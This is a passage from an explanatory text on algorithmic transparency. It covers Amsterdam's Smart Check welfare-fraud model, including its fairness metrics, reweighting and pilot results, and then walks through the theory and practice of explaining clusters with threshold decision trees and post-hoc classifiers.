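- the results of its bias tests
- an entry in the Algorithm Register, the Dutch government's public website about the algorithms it uses.

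This covers much of what Loi and colleagues mean by design publicity. Data protection law prevented the city from sharing records of individual applicants, so the journalists wrote tests, and officials ran them on the real data and sent back the totals. According to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, this arrangement was the first of its kind, as far as its journalists know. The journalists had to trust the city's totals, although these largely agreed with the city's internal reports.

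### What the model itself could reveal

Anyone with the model could see which features raised a score and by how much. The features included the applicant's total assets, any previous benefits and the number of addresses on file. The journalists used the model to score an imaginary applicant. If a curve had shown a heavy penalty for moving house, they could have asked the city to justify it.

The final model didn't use gender, nationality or age, and its designers tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postcodes. The City of Amsterdam's *The Fairness Handbook* (2022), a manual for the city's developers, warns that removing sensitive features often isn't enough, because other features can be correlated with them. A readable model helps only partly with this problem. The curve for addresses shows how much each extra address adds to the score, but finding out whether migrants tend to have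 more addresses than other applicants requires data about the applicants.

The most useful early criticism required only a list of the model's inputs, not the curves. In late 2021 the city presented its plans to the Participation Council, an advisory body of welfare recipients and their advocates. The council objected to the use of year of birth, among other things, and the city then removed age and reduced the number of features. The city could have published the same list of inputs for a black box.

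In March 2022 the council asked the city to stop the project. It considered the use of personal data disproportionate when only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent. This objection was to the system's purpose, so changing the curves could not have resolved it.

### Problems in the training data

The city trained Smart Check on about 3,400 past investigations, each labelled according to whether the case had been worth investigating, a judgement the city admitted was open to interpretation. If caseworkers had been too quick to label migrants' applications as suspicious, the model would have learned to do the same. The curves of an explainable boosting machine show what the model learned from its labels, but not whether the labels were right.

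The training cases were also unusual. Over half had the label "investigation worthy", whereas in practice caseworkers flagged only about 7 per cent of welfare recipients. This affects what a score means. Suppose exactly half the training cases deserved investigation, compared with 7 per cent of real applications, and the two sets were otherwise alike. In the training data, a score of 0.56 means odds of 0.56 to 0.44, or about 1.27. To get the odds for real applications, we have to multiply by 7/93:

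$$1.27\times\frac{7}{93}\approx 0.096$$

These odds mean a probability of about 9 per cent, so the city would be investigating people who had a 91 per cent chance of having done nothing wrong. The 7 per cent is only a rough guide, since it counts the people who were flagged, and caseworkers may have missed others.

Additive models usually work in log-odds, where correcting this mismatch changes only the constant. All the curves could therefore be right while every score was much too high. Reading the curves would not reveal the problem, but a reader of the documentation could compare the two percentages. The City of Amsterdam handbook recommends that training data have similar proportions to the population, although this recommendation mainly concerns demographic groups.

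The city also had trouble reproducing its own analysis. When officials re-ran parts of it for the journalists, they couldn't recreate the original split between training and test data. Developers normally set aside test cases because a model tends to do better on cases it has already seen. The officials' results for a later version of the model also differed from those in the city's bias report by more than rounding could explain, although Lighthouse Reports found them substantively the same.

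Without the original split, nobody can be sure that a new test set contains only cases that weren't used to train the model. This is a failure of algorithmic transparency as Roscher and colleagues define it, and it happened even though all of the model's curves were available. Keeping a list of which cases went into which set would have prevented it.

### Two ways to count unfair flags

The city also had to decide what it would mean for Smart Check to treat groups equally. It chose the *false positive share*, which is the number of people wrongly flagged in a group divided by everyone in the group. One rival is the *false discovery rate*, which divides the same number by only the people flagged. Lighthouse Reports gives these figures for the original model:

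| Measure | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of the group | 53.04% | 34.58% |
| False positive share | 17.68% | 13.70% |
| False discovery rate | 33.33% | 39.60% |

The model was unfair to non-Dutch applicants by the city's measure, the false positive share, but unfair to Dutch applicants by the rival measure, the false discovery rate, because a larger share of their flags were mistakes. Both findings are correct. The false positive share equals the false discovery rate multiplied by the share of the group flagged, which for non-Dutch applicants is 0.3333 × 53.04 per cent, or 17.68 per cent. The model was right more often when it flagged non-Dutch applicants, but it flagged so many of them that a larger share faced a needless investigation.

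The city chose the false positive share because it wanted to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly and thought the false discovery rate was too narrowly about efficiency. That is a sensible reason, but the false positive share can make a gap look small because its denominator includes people whose applications did need investigating, who couldn't be wrongly flagged. The false positive rate, which ProPublica emphasised in its criticism of COMPAS, covers only people whose applications did not need investigating. Among them, the model flagged 43.88 per cent of the non-Dutch and 25.86 per cent of the Dutch. By this rate, non-Dutch applicants were 70 per cent more likely to be wrongly flagged, compared with about 30 per cent by the city's measure.

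Reducing bias by one measure need not increase it by another, even when groups really differ in how often investigation is warranted, though Lighthouse Reports says it "will always" do so. Its figures imply that about 60 per cent of the non-Dutch applicants in this dataset and 47 per cent of the Dutch ones needed investigating. A perfect model would flag exactly those people, so neither group would have false positives, and the gap in the share flagged would shrink from 18 percentage points to 13. The conflict arises because real models make mistakes, which generally make it impossible to equalise every measure at once.

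The choice of measure is only partly technical. Lawyers and data scientists are often unsure how far quantitative methods overlap with the legal test for discrimination, according to a report from Eindhoven's technical university (TUe, 2026). Smart Check's curves couldn't have shown which measure the city had chosen, or why.

### The first test and the reweighting

The city tested the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff re-examined the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as people with a Western one, and men were 14 per cent more likely than women. The city also tested its caseworkers, which organisations rarely do before introducing a model. The caseworkers, by contrast, wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

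Recent cases, fresh judgements about them and a record of each applicant's group were therefore enough to discover the first bias without live use, and the same test would have worked on a black-box model.

To correct the bias, the city used reweighting, which makes some training cases count for more than others. In an invented example, the data contains 100 Western applicants, 40 of them labelled worthy of investigation, and 100 non-Western applicants, 60 of them with that label. The developers could count each of the 40 as 1.25 cases and each of the 60 as 0.83, and adjust the remaining cases in the opposite direction. Each group would then have about 50 cases with the label and 50 without it, so the model could no longer improve its fit just by learning which features are associated with a non-Western nationality. The city adjusted its weights in the same directions.

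The reweighted model wrongly flagged almost equal shares of Western and non-Western applicants, but the gap in the false discovery rate between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants grew substantially. The first model had already wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other people, and this gap widened in the reweighted model. The city hadn't looked for this because its bias analysis didn't consider whether applicants had children. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that equal results for migrants overall could hide unfair treatment of migrant women.

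Nationality wasn't one of the model's 15 features, so reweighting could only work by changing how the model used those features. Someone who compared the two versions could see which curves had changed, but would need the design record to learn that the city had adjusted them to promote one kind of equality and had made no such adjustment for sex or parenthood.

### The 2023 pilot

The city used the reweighted model on real applications in the spring and summer of 2023. The model assessed 1,582 applications and flagged 408 (Çapkurt, 2025, *Rechtsbescherming tegen risicoprofilering op basis van de AVG, het EVRM*). Staff went through a checklist before passing a flagged case on. One question was whether the model's three most important data points for the application clearly suggested something was wrong. This check is a practical use for the exact explanations that such a model provides.

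The pilot's results looked like the reverse of the first test's. Women were now 22 per cent more likely to be wrongly flagged than men, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones. Lighthouse Reports also found that the number of investigations had mostly gone up, while the chance that an investigation was warranted had barely changed. It suspects the threshold was too low, which is consistent with the mismatch in the training data. The city could have fixed that by raising it, but the reversal is harder to explain.

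The City of Amsterdam gives a more favourable account. In its final evaluation, the city concluded that the model appeared to do better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, but that the bias analysis was inconclusive. Çapkurt, drawing on the city's documents, reports that the model selected cases more effectively than the manual process. Çapkurt is vice-chair of the city's Personal Data Commission, which had approved the project.

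The two accounts of performance are hard to reconcile. "Fewer false positives" might mean that a smaller share of the flags were wrong, which is possible even if more people were wrongly flagged. Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the manual process during the pilot, so the city couldn't compare the two on the same applications. If so, any claim that one performed better depends on comparing different periods, and the applicants may have changed between them.

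The city's caution about bias seems justified. Suppose half of the 408 flags were wrong and equal numbers of men and women applied. A 22 per cent gap would then mean about 112 wrongly flagged women and 92 wrongly flagged men. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large more than one time in ten, so a pilot of this size can't settle whether the model was fair. The pilot's pattern also matched the caseworkers' earlier one, so some of it may have come from who applied or how staff judged the cases.

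In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the project because the city couldn't rule out discrimination with certainty. Çapkurt objects that nobody can rule out bias with certainty, and that the question is how much is acceptable. The decision also returned the screening to caseworkers, whose own bias the city had measured but not corrected. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, says in the article on the Pulitzer Center's website that he finds this difficult. The Participation Council had a stronger argument for stopping, because it objected to scoring every applicant and so didn't need to show that the model was worse than the caseworkers.

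Live use therefore revealed two problems that earlier inspection had missed. The model flagged about a quarter of applications, which someone who knew how the city had selected its training cases could have anticipated, at least roughly. The fairness the city had achieved on its test data also might not last, and nobody could have learned this from the curves or the documents.

### What the public register left out

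*Researchworthiness*, the Algorithm Register's public entry for Smart Check, lists three advantages of the model. The city last changed the entry in September 2025, two years after the pilot ended. The entry marks the model as out of use but doesn't give the pilot's results.

| Advantage in the register | Pilot according to Lighthouse Reports | Pilot according to the city |
|---|---|---|
| More equal treatment of groups on almost all sensitive characteristics | Women and Dutch applicants wrongly flagged more often | Bias analysis inconclusive |
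| Better than staff at choosing cases to investigate | Little change in the share of investigations that were warranted | Model appeared better than the old method |
| Fewer unnecessary investigations | More investigations, with many people wrongly flagged | Fewer false positives |

Even by the city's own account, the evaluation didn't confirm the first advantage. The entry presents the bias analysis from before the pilot as if nothing had happened since. It also covers the sources of data, the impact assessments and the steps at which staff review a case, so a visitor would learn a good deal about how the city intended the system to work, but not why the city abandoned it.

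The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Focus on AI in central government* (2024) found that only 5 per cent of the 433 AI systems reported by 70 national government organisations were in the register. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, notes that there are still comparatively few independent evaluations of deployed public-sector systems.

Rotterdam was much less open. From 2017 to 2021 it used a model built by the consultancy Accenture to look for welfare fraud. Lighthouse Reports says the system scored people on details such as their mental health history, their relationships and the languages they spoke. The city told the journalists that it had never run code to check whether the model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups. Feathers reports in *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* that the journalists negotiated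 for a year to get the model file. They got the training data only because officials had unknowingly left it in the source code of some charts.

With those files, the journalists could measure how much a single feature, such as being a parent, changed a person's score. They found that the model discriminated by ethnicity and gender. Access to the model and its data mattered more here than being able to read the model directly. In Amsterdam, too, the most serious findings came from tests on data that the public couldn't see.

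Disclosure to journalists also doesn't guarantee that applicants get an explanation. Amsterdam told people on the application form that it used Smart Check and let them opt out, though nobody did. Çapkurt found it unclear whether the city told applicants why the model had flagged them. Dutch case law requires authorities to be able to explain why they checked someone.

The EU's AI Act would probably treat a system like Smart Check as high-risk, because it helps a public authority assess claims for benefits. The Act requires such systems to have technical documentation, human oversight and an entry in an EU database, and it gives people a right to an explanation of the system's role in decisions that significantly harm them. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment postponed the high-risk duties for uses such as welfare to 2 December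 2027.

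## Clusters described by a small decision tree

The clusters that k-means produces are often hard to describe in words. Explainable clustering therefore makes the clusters the leaves of a small decision tree. Since 2020, theorists have worked out how much worse this can make the clusters.

### Why k-means groups are hard to describe

Suppose the bank runs k-means on its applicants' incomes $x_1$ and debts $x_2$, in thousands of dollars, and gets two centres, (30, 10) and (50, 20). An applicant is equally far from both centres when

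$$(x_1-30)^2+(x_2-10)^2=(x_1-50)^2+(x_2-20)^2$$

The squared terms cancel, which leaves $2x_1+x_2=95$. An applicant therefore belongs to the second group if twice her income plus her debts exceeds 95 thousand dollars. Nobody at the bank chose this formula, and it is hard to interpret. With twenty features, it would have a term for every feature in which the two centres differ. Gupta, Pittu and colleagues (2023), in *The Price of Explainability for Clustering*, point out that a cluster may need up to $k-1$ such boundaries, one for each of the other clusters.

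Reducing the number of features beforehand helps only to a limited extent. If the bank keeps only five features, k-means still combines all five to assign clusters. Methods that compress the data into a few new features usually build each one from several old ones, so the original features are already combined before clustering starts.

A threshold tree avoids mixing features because each question concerns a single feature, such as "Is income at most 40 thousand?" A tree with $k$ leaves has $k-1$ questions, so it uses at most $k-1$ features, even if the data has hundreds. For example, a tree that sorts applicants into five groups, with one leaf per group, uses at most four features.

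Some data needs all $k-1$ features. Dasgupta and colleagues give an example that amounts to a shop with $k$ customers, where one bought nothing and each of the others bought a single item that nobody else bought. Giving every customer a separate cluster makes the clustering cost zero. If the tree leaves out one of the items, it can't distinguish the customer who bought that item from the one who bought nothing, so the two share a cluster and the clustering cost is above zero.

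Even when a tree uses all its questions, its clusters usually fit the data less well than unrestricted ones. The price of explainability is the worst-case ratio between the cost of the best threshold-tree clustering and the cost of the best unrestricted clustering. Theorists calculate it for k-means and for k-medians, which sums the absolute differences in each feature instead of their squares.

### One question for two clusters

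With two clusters, the tree consists of a single question. Dasgupta and colleagues proved that, for any number of points and features, there is always a question that gives a k-means cost at most 4 times the best possible, and one that gives a k-medians cost at most 2 times the best possible.

The UCSD ML blog post *Explainable 2-means Clustering* gives a short proof for k-means with a looser factor of 11. The idea is that if no single question separates two clusters well, the clusters are not very compact. Take the two centres of the best clustering, and say that a question makes a mistake when it separates a point from its own centre. Let $t$ be the fewest mistakes any question makes. In any feature, a threshold halfway between the two centres then makes at least $t$ mistakes, and each of those points is at least half the gap away from its own centre. The best clustering's sum of squared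 distances therefore already includes at least $t$ such distances in every feature, so moving $t$ points to the wrong centre increases that sum by at most a constant factor.

The factor of 2 for k-medians can't be improved in general, because Dasgupta and colleagues found data with $d$ features on which every question gives clusters whose k-medians objective is at least $2-1/d$ times the optimum. For k-means, the ratio in their examples approaches 3, so the best possible factor for two clusters is between 3 and 4 when there are many features.

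### Choosing questions by counting mistakes

For more than two clusters, Dasgupta and colleagues build the tree with an algorithm called iterative mistake minimisation (IMM):

1. Run an ordinary clustering algorithm and label each point with its nearest centre. This is the reference clustering.
2. For every feature, consider each threshold that leaves at least one centre on either side, and count how many points it separates from their own centres.
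3. Use the feature and threshold with the fewest mistakes as the question.
4. Set the mistaken points aside so that they don't affect later questions, and repeat the search in each branch that still has more than one centre.
5. Stop when every branch has exactly one centre.

The finished tree sorts the mistaken points by the same questions as all the others and places them in a different cluster from their reference one. In an illustration with five clusters, the four questions produced 1, 2, 12 and 0 mistakes.

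A standard decision-tree algorithm trained on the reference labels can produce very poor clusters. Dasgupta and colleagues describe data with 500 points near (−2, 0), 500 near (2, 0) and two outliers far above them, at (−2, $v$) and (2, $v$). The best three clusters are the two large groups and the pair of outliers. A standard algorithm first separates the large groups, because that split gets most of the labels right, but it also separates the outliers from each other. With one split left, at least one outlier has to share a cluster with a large group, and the total distance from points to their cluster centres grows without limit as $v$ increases. IMM splits on height first, because that split makes no mistakes.

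If the IMM tree is $H$ questions deep, its k-medians objective is at most $2H+1$ times that of the reference clustering, and its k-means objective is at most $8Hk+2$ times. For five clusters and the greatest possible depth of four, these factors are 9 and 162. They were the first guarantees that didn't depend on the number of points or features, but a factor of 162 gives little assurance of a good clustering. It is this large partly because IMM counts misplaced points without measuring how far each one ends up from its new centre.

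### Choosing questions at random

Several teams independently found that choosing the tree's questions at random gives a better guarantee. The Random Thresholds algorithm starts with the reference centres and repeatedly picks a threshold uniformly at random from all those that separate some of them, until every centre has its own leaf. It is more likely to split on a feature in which the centres are widely spread. *Nearly-Tight and Oblivious Algorithms for Explainable Clustering* stresses that this kind of algorithm never looks at the data points.

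Suppose the centres are (0, 0) and (4, 3), and one of the points is (1, 0). Its k-medians cost is 1, its distance from the first centre. Its distance from the second is 3 + 3 = 6. The thresholds that separate the centres cover 4 units of the first feature and 3 of the second. Only those between 0 and 1 on the first feature separate the point from its own centre, so the probability of a mistake is 1/7. The expected cost is

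$$\frac67\times 1+\frac17\times 6=\frac{12}{7}\approx 1.71$$

If the second centre were ten times as far away, at (40, 30), the penalty for a mistake would be 69, but its probability would be only 1/70. The expected cost would be 138/70, or about 1.97. As the centre moves farther away, the penalty rises but the probability falls, so the expected cost stays below 2 at any distance.

An algorithm that looked at the data would have avoided any mistake here by asking about the second feature, which always leaves this point with its centre. But because the random algorithm ignores the points, the same bound applies to each of them, and adding up the expected costs gives a bound for the whole dataset. A single run can still produce a bad tree, so the bank should make several and keep the one with the lowest cost.

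Gupta and colleagues proved that for $k$ clusters the expected k-medians cost is at most $1+H_{k-1}$ times the reference cost, where

$$H_{k-1}=1+\frac12+\frac13+\dots+\frac1{k-1}$$

is a harmonic number, not the depth $H$ in the IMM bound. The factor is 2 for two clusters, about 3.08 for five and 3.83 for ten. The corresponding worst-case guarantees for IMM are 3, 9 and 19. Random Thresholds does no better than $1+H_{k-1}$ when all the other centres are equally and extremely far from a point, each along a different feature.

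Gupta and colleagues also constructed data on which every threshold tree has a cost at least $(1-o(1))\ln k$ times the optimum, where $o(1)$ shrinks towards zero as $k$ grows, so no other way of building the tree can do much better when $k$ is large. Their data has one centre at zero, surrounded by points that each lie one unit away along a different feature. Every other centre has the value 1 on its own set of features and 0 on the rest. To separate such a centre from the one at zero, the tree must split on a feature in its set. That split also cuts off the surrounding point on the same feature, which then has to join a distant centre. The sets are chosen so that any collection containing at least one feature from each is large, which forces the tree to cut off many points.

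The upper and lower bounds therefore agree up to lower-order terms for large $k$, but they don't determine the exact price for ten clusters. The same construction shows that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can always find a tree whose cost is within about $\tfrac12\ln k$ times that of the best tree.

### A proof with alarm clocks

Gupta and colleagues give a short proof that the price of explainability for k-medians grows like $\ln k$. The proof is easiest to follow when a point is at zero, its nearest centre is at distance 1, and each other centre $i$ is at distance $d_i$ along its own feature. Each random question then removes one centre from the point's branch, with probability proportional to that centre's distance, and the point is assigned to the last centre left.

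Suppose each centre has an alarm clock that rings at a random time, drawn from an exponential distribution whose rate is the centre's distance. The chance that a given clock rings first is proportional to its rate. The exponential distribution is memoryless, so the time already spent waiting doesn't affect which clock rings next. The order in which the clocks ring therefore has the same distribution as the order in which the questions remove the centres.

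The point ends up with a distant centre $i$ only if clock $i$ rings last among the distant centres and the nearest centre's clock rings before it. Let $Q_i$ be the probability that clock $i$ is last among the distant ones. The nearest centre's clock has rate 1, so the probability that it has rung by time $t$ is at most $t$. A late time for clock $i$ makes this more likely, so the worst case is that clock $i$ comes last exactly when it rings in the latest $Q_i$ share of its possible times. Integrating over those times gives a probability of at most $Q_i(1-\ln Q_i)/d_i$ that the point ends up with centre $i$. The cost is then $d_i$, which cancels the distance in the denominator. The distant centres together add at most

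$$\sum_i \left(Q_i-Q_i\ln Q_i\right)\le 1+\ln(k-1)$$

to the expected cost, because the $Q_i$ add up to 1 and the entropy $-\sum_i Q_i\ln Q_i$ of $k-1$ outcomes is at most $\ln(k-1)$. The nearest centre adds at most 1, so the total is at most $2+\ln(k-1)$, or 4.2 for ten clusters.

In general, one cut can remove several centres at once, so Gupta and colleagues give each possible cut a clock instead. This argument gives a bound of 7.8 for ten clusters, about twice the exact bound of $1+H_{k-1}$, though it grows at the same rate. Proving the exact bound takes a much longer argument.

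### The price for k-means, and later results

The cancellation fails for k-means because it squares the distances. In the example above, the cost of misplacing the point (1, 0) would be 3² + 3² = 18, so the expected cost would be 24/7, or about 3.4. With the second centre at (40, 30), the expected cost would be nearly 36 and would keep rising as the centre moved away. Algorithms for k-means therefore choose thresholds from a different distribution. Even so, on some data any single question multiplies the cost by a factor proportional to $k$.

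Gupta and colleagues showed that the price of explainability for k-means lies between order $k$ and order $k\ln\ln k$. The gap is small, since $\ln\ln k$ is still below 2 when $k$ is 1,000. *SpEx* (Argov and Wagner, 2025) still gives this as the best known range. The upper bound is lower for data with few features. According to Gupta and colleagues, Charikar and Hu proved that with $d$ features the price is at most $k^{1-2/d}$ times a power of $\log k$, so with two features only the logarithmic factor remains.

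In 2026 an AI system called Algorithmist proved several further results. Kulkarni (2026), in *Early Discoveries of Algorithm II*, describes it as a team of language-model agents, some of which write proofs and code while others review them. One result is that a deterministic algorithm can achieve the $1+H_{k-1}$ factor for k-medians, in polynomial time if the number of clusters or the number of features is fixed. At least one tree must meet this bound, because the random trees meet it on average. Algorithmist showed that only a limited list of thresholds matters and used dynamic programming to search the trees built from them. A deterministic algorithm would suit a bank that has to reproduce its groups for an auditor. The mathematical advance is modest, because with a fixed number of clusters one could in principle try every tree.

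Algorithmist also extended the k-means result to distances raised to any power $p>2$, proving a price of order $k^{p-1}\log\log k$. It also showed how to build the tree with differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's record can affect the output. Random Thresholds uses only the centres, so choosing them with a private method makes the whole tree private, with the same expected increase in cost. However, Algorithmist proved that no private method can keep the cost within a fixed multiple of the optimum, even for a single cluster, so some additional cost is unavoidable.

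### What trees cost on real data

Real data is usually much kinder than the worst case. Fleissner, Zarvandi and Ghoshdastidar (2024), in *Explainable Clustering Beyond Worst-Case Guarantees*, cite experiments in which the price was close to 1 on several real datasets. They explain this by how well single features separate the clusters. For each pair of clusters, they find the feature with the largest gap between the centres, measured in standard deviations. The square of that gap for the worst-separated pair is the explainability-to-noise ratio, $q$. For k-medians with $k$ clusters of equal size, and the most favourable constants, they prove that some tree has a price of at most

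$$1+\frac{(4+2\pi^2/3)\,k(k-1)}{\sqrt q}$$

The price therefore approaches 1 as the clusters move apart. But with five clusters, the centres would have to be about 212 standard deviations apart for this bound to fall to 2. The theorem explains why better separation helps, but not why the measured prices are so low.

A low price of explainability doesn't show that a tree has found the right groups. Fleissner and colleagues also point out that a tree can recover the true clusters almost perfectly while its price stays well above 1, because a few points assigned to distant clusters can add a lot to the cost.

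Argov and Wagner measured agreement between groupings instead of cost, using the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for agreement no better than chance. The table shows their results for trees built from a k-means reference. EMN, named after Esfandiari, Mirrokni and Narayanan, improves on IMM by also considering how evenly each question divides the centres. CART is a standard decision-tree algorithm, here trained on the k-means labels.

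| Dataset | Features | Clusters | k-means and true classes | EMN tree and true classes | EMN tree and k-means | CART tree and k-means |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast Cancer | 30 | 2 | 0.491 | 0.491 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Iris | 4 | 3 | 0.641 | 0.576 | 0.772 | 0.772 |
| Ecoli | 7 | 8 | 0.489 | 0.456 | 0.873 | 0.840 |
| Beans | 16 | 7 | 0.572 | 0.563 | 0.780 | 0.757 |
| MNIST | 512 | 10 | 0.364 | 0.250 | 0.420 | 0.229 |
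| CIFAR-10 | 512 | 10 | 0.636 | 0.314 | 0.387 | 0.037 |
| Caltech 101 | 512 | 101 | 0.405 | 0.249 | 0.416 | 0.003 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 768 | 20 | 0.502 | 0.115 | 0.163 | 0.006 |

On the first four datasets, which contain ordinary measurements, the EMN trees stay fairly close to k-means and lose little agreement with the true classes. They do much worse on the last four, which contain pictures and texts that a neural network has converted into 512 or 768 numbers. None of those numbers means much by itself, so a question like "is number 217 below 0.03?" would explain nothing even if the tree matched k-means perfectly.

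The perfect score for Breast Cancer means that one question about one of the 30 features reproduces the k-means groups exactly, but those groups match the actual diagnoses only moderately. Perhaps one feature has much larger values than the others, so k-means mostly follows it.

CART's performance drops sharply on the larger datasets. Argov and Wagner attribute this to its objective, which favors questions that separate points from different clusters but does not directly penalize splitting a cluster.

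### Other references, more leaves and wider questions

SpEx, Argov and Wagner's own method, can imitate a reference clustering that has no centres. It links every pair of points that share a reference cluster, then looks for questions that cut few links relative to the number on each side. The reference can therefore come from spectral clustering, which follows chains of neighbouring points and can find curved groups that k-means would break up. On Breast Cancer, spectral clustering scores 0.743 for agreement with the diagnoses, the SpEx tree that imitates it scores 0.694, and the k-means tree scores 0.491. Changing the reference helped far more here than a better imitation of k-means could have. But across eight datasets, SpEx with a spectral reference beat EMN on only four by the same index, tied on one and lost on three, and the gain was large only on Breast Cancer and Ecoli. SpEx also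 has no guaranteed limit on how much clustering quality is lost by using a tree.

Another option is to allow more leaves than clusters. Frost, Moshkovitz and Rashtchian, three of the inventors of IMM, do this in *ExKMC* (2020). Their algorithm starts from a tree with $k$ leaves and adds questions that bring it closer to the reference clustering. On many datasets, the ratio of the tree's k-means cost to the reference cost fell to 1.0 as the number of leaves grew from $k$ to $4k$. For the bank's five groups, that could mean 20 leaves and 19 questions. Some groups would then be spread over several leaves, and a loan officer would have to describe each of them as several alternative sets of applicants.

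In theory, a few extra leaves can greatly reduce the k-means price. Gupta and colleagues cite a result by Makarychev and Shan that with $(1+\delta)k$ leaves the price is at most of order $\ln^2 k\,\ln\ln k/\delta$, which grows far more slowly than $k$. *Explaining Kernel Clustering via Decision Trees* (2024) cites a proof by Deng and colleagues that reducing the tree's depth is impossible in general for k-means and k-medians.

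Suzuki, Ikeda and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Clustering via Optimal Multi-way Decision Trees*, get shallower trees by letting a question have more than two answers. They divide each numerical feature into intervals and list every combination of intervals as a candidate cluster. An optimisation program then chooses the set of candidates that covers every point exactly once with the lowest total k-means cost. The method uses no reference clustering, and its result is the best possible, but only for the intervals it started with.

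On measurements of 210 wheat kernels, the new method produced a tree with a single three-way split, and its clusters agreed with the true varieties at 0.614. The usual two-step approach, k-means followed by CART, scored 0.497 or 0.523 and needed trees three splits deep. The methods also chose different numbers of clusters, so tree construction may not account for the whole difference. On 845 vehicle outlines, the new method took between 25 and 87 seconds. Its agreement with the vehicle types was only 0.107 or 0.114, but this was still higher than the older methods achieved.

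A tree can also reproduce k-means clusters exactly if each question may combine several features. Argov and Wagner note that this avoids any loss in clustering quality but arguably makes the result less explainable. For the bank's two groups, the question would be whether twice the income plus the debts exceeds $95,000.

### Rules and prototypes

A tree is not the only way to describe clusters. Hu and colleagues compare several descriptions of the same three clusters in two features, $F_1$ and $F_2$. The tree first asks whether $F_2$ is below 2.5. If so, the point belongs to cluster 1, and if not, it belongs to cluster 2 when $F_1$ is above 3 and to cluster 3 otherwise. The rules are separate statements:

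- Cluster 1: $F_1<2.5$ and $F_2<2.5$
- Cluster 2: $F_1>3$ and $F_2>2$
- Cluster 3: $F_1<2.5$ and $F_2>3$

A reader can understand each of these three rules on its own, whereas the lower questions in a tree depend on the earlier answers. But rules can overlap or leave gaps. For example, the point (4, 1) satisfies none of the three rules, while the tree puts it in cluster 1. Algorithms that write rules for existing clusters therefore try to cover as many members of each cluster and as few other points as possible, while limiting the length of each rule.

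A prototype is a typical member that represents its cluster, and each new point joins the cluster whose prototype it most resembles. In the same example, the prototypes are (1, 1), (4.5, 4.5) and (1, 5). Prototypes suit pictures, because people can recognise a typical picture even when they can't interpret its individual features. For the bank's applicants, prototypes would bring back the original problem, since resemblance again combines every feature.

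Hu and colleagues also describe clusters as regions with flat sides. Diagonal sides can fit the data more closely, but each one is defined by another combination of features.

### Whether the tree is the clustering or an explanation of it

Hu and colleagues classify all these methods by the stage at which they introduce interpretability. Pre-clustering methods choose or construct understandable features before grouping the data. In-clustering methods, such as that of Suzuki and colleagues, correspond to interpretable models, and post-clustering methods correspond to post-hoc explanations. Hu and colleagues classify IMM and ExKMC as post-clustering because both approximate a reference clustering.

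Lv, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Clustering Ensemble*, also call IMM a post-clustering method, and they give their own tree the same label. They build this tree by running k-means many times and choosing the questions most strongly associated with all the resulting groupings at once. The label is slightly awkward for their tree because there is no single clustering for it to explain.

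Argov and Wagner disagree with this classification. They call threshold trees intrinsically explainable and contrast them with post-hoc methods, which leave the original model unchanged. Dasgupta and colleagues use a third term, "pre-modeling" explainability, because they want to explain the data rather than an existing black box. That term fits IMM poorly, since the algorithm begins by running k-means.

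Whether the tree is an interpretable model or a surrogate depends on how the bank uses it. In the IMM illustration with five clusters, the tree put 15 points in different clusters than the reference did. If the bank sorts applicants with the tree, those 15 belong to the groups the tree gives them. Every path then shows exactly how the tree assigned an applicant, so the tree is an interpretable model. If the bank keeps the k-means groups and uses the tree only to describe them, the tree is a surrogate, and its explanation is wrong for those 15 because it places them in groups they aren't in.

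Hu and colleagues are right about the tree's origin, but Argov and Wagner are right about what it is when it assigns the points, which seems more important for an applicant. SpEx can also build a tree directly from the data without any reference, and nobody could tell from a finished tree which way it was built. The origin still matters for design transparency, because a tree that imitates k-means inherits whatever was arbitrary about the k-means groups.

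### Whether a short tree gives a reason

Given the groups, a path through the tree explains why a person is in one and not another, but it can't show that the groups exist outside the model. The $1+H_{k-1}$ bound holds for every dataset, including one whose points are spread evenly with no groups. If the bank asked for five centres on such data, K-medians would still return them, and some tree would describe them while increasing the total distance from points to centres by a factor of at most 3.08. A short tree that increases this distance only slightly is therefore no evidence that the bank has discovered five kinds of applicant.

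The questions can also mislead readers about what the members of a cluster have in common. If income and debts separate two clusters equally well, the tree needs only one of them, and a reader may conclude that the other doesn't matter. A cluster that splits off at the first question is described by only one condition, though its members may be alike in many other ways. It would help to show each cluster's average values for the other features alongside the tree.

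Researchers mostly measure the interpretability of clusters by the size of their description. The measures in Hu and colleagues' tables include the number of leaves, the length of rules, the number of prototypes and weighted average depth, which is the average number of questions a point passes through. A tree can score well on all of these even if readers don't understand its questions. Suzuki and colleagues' tree for the 845 vehicle outlines, with the number of clusters tuned by one standard index, has three leaves and a single question, so it would do well on any such measure. The question is about the "scaled variance along the minor axis", and the three groups have little to do with the types of vehicle.

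## Explaining clusters after they have been found

Describing clusters briefly with a threshold tree usually means moving some points to a different cluster. An analyst who wants to leave the clusters unchanged can explain them afterwards with tools made for supervised models. These tools explain predictions, so the analyst treats each point's cluster number as its label.

### Cluster, classify, explain

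Suppose the bank has sorted its applicants into groups with k-means. It trains a classifier, such as a set of boosted trees, to predict an applicant's group from her features. It applies SHAP, which uses Shapley values to divide each of the classifier's predictions among the features. The bank might learn that an applicant's debts raised her predicted probability of belonging to the third group by 0.4.

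A common strategy is to train a classifier to predict cluster membership and then explain the classifier, according to Connor, Jurek-Loughrey and colleagues (2026) in *Beyond Feature Importance*. They add that nobody has systematically tested whether tools for explaining predictions can also find the patterns that define a cluster. In *Explainable Evidential Clustering*, Lopes de Souza, Bakhti and colleagues (2025) describe a version that uses a decision tree as the classifier. Analysts then usually judge the explanation by its fidelity, the share of points on which the tree and the clustering agree.

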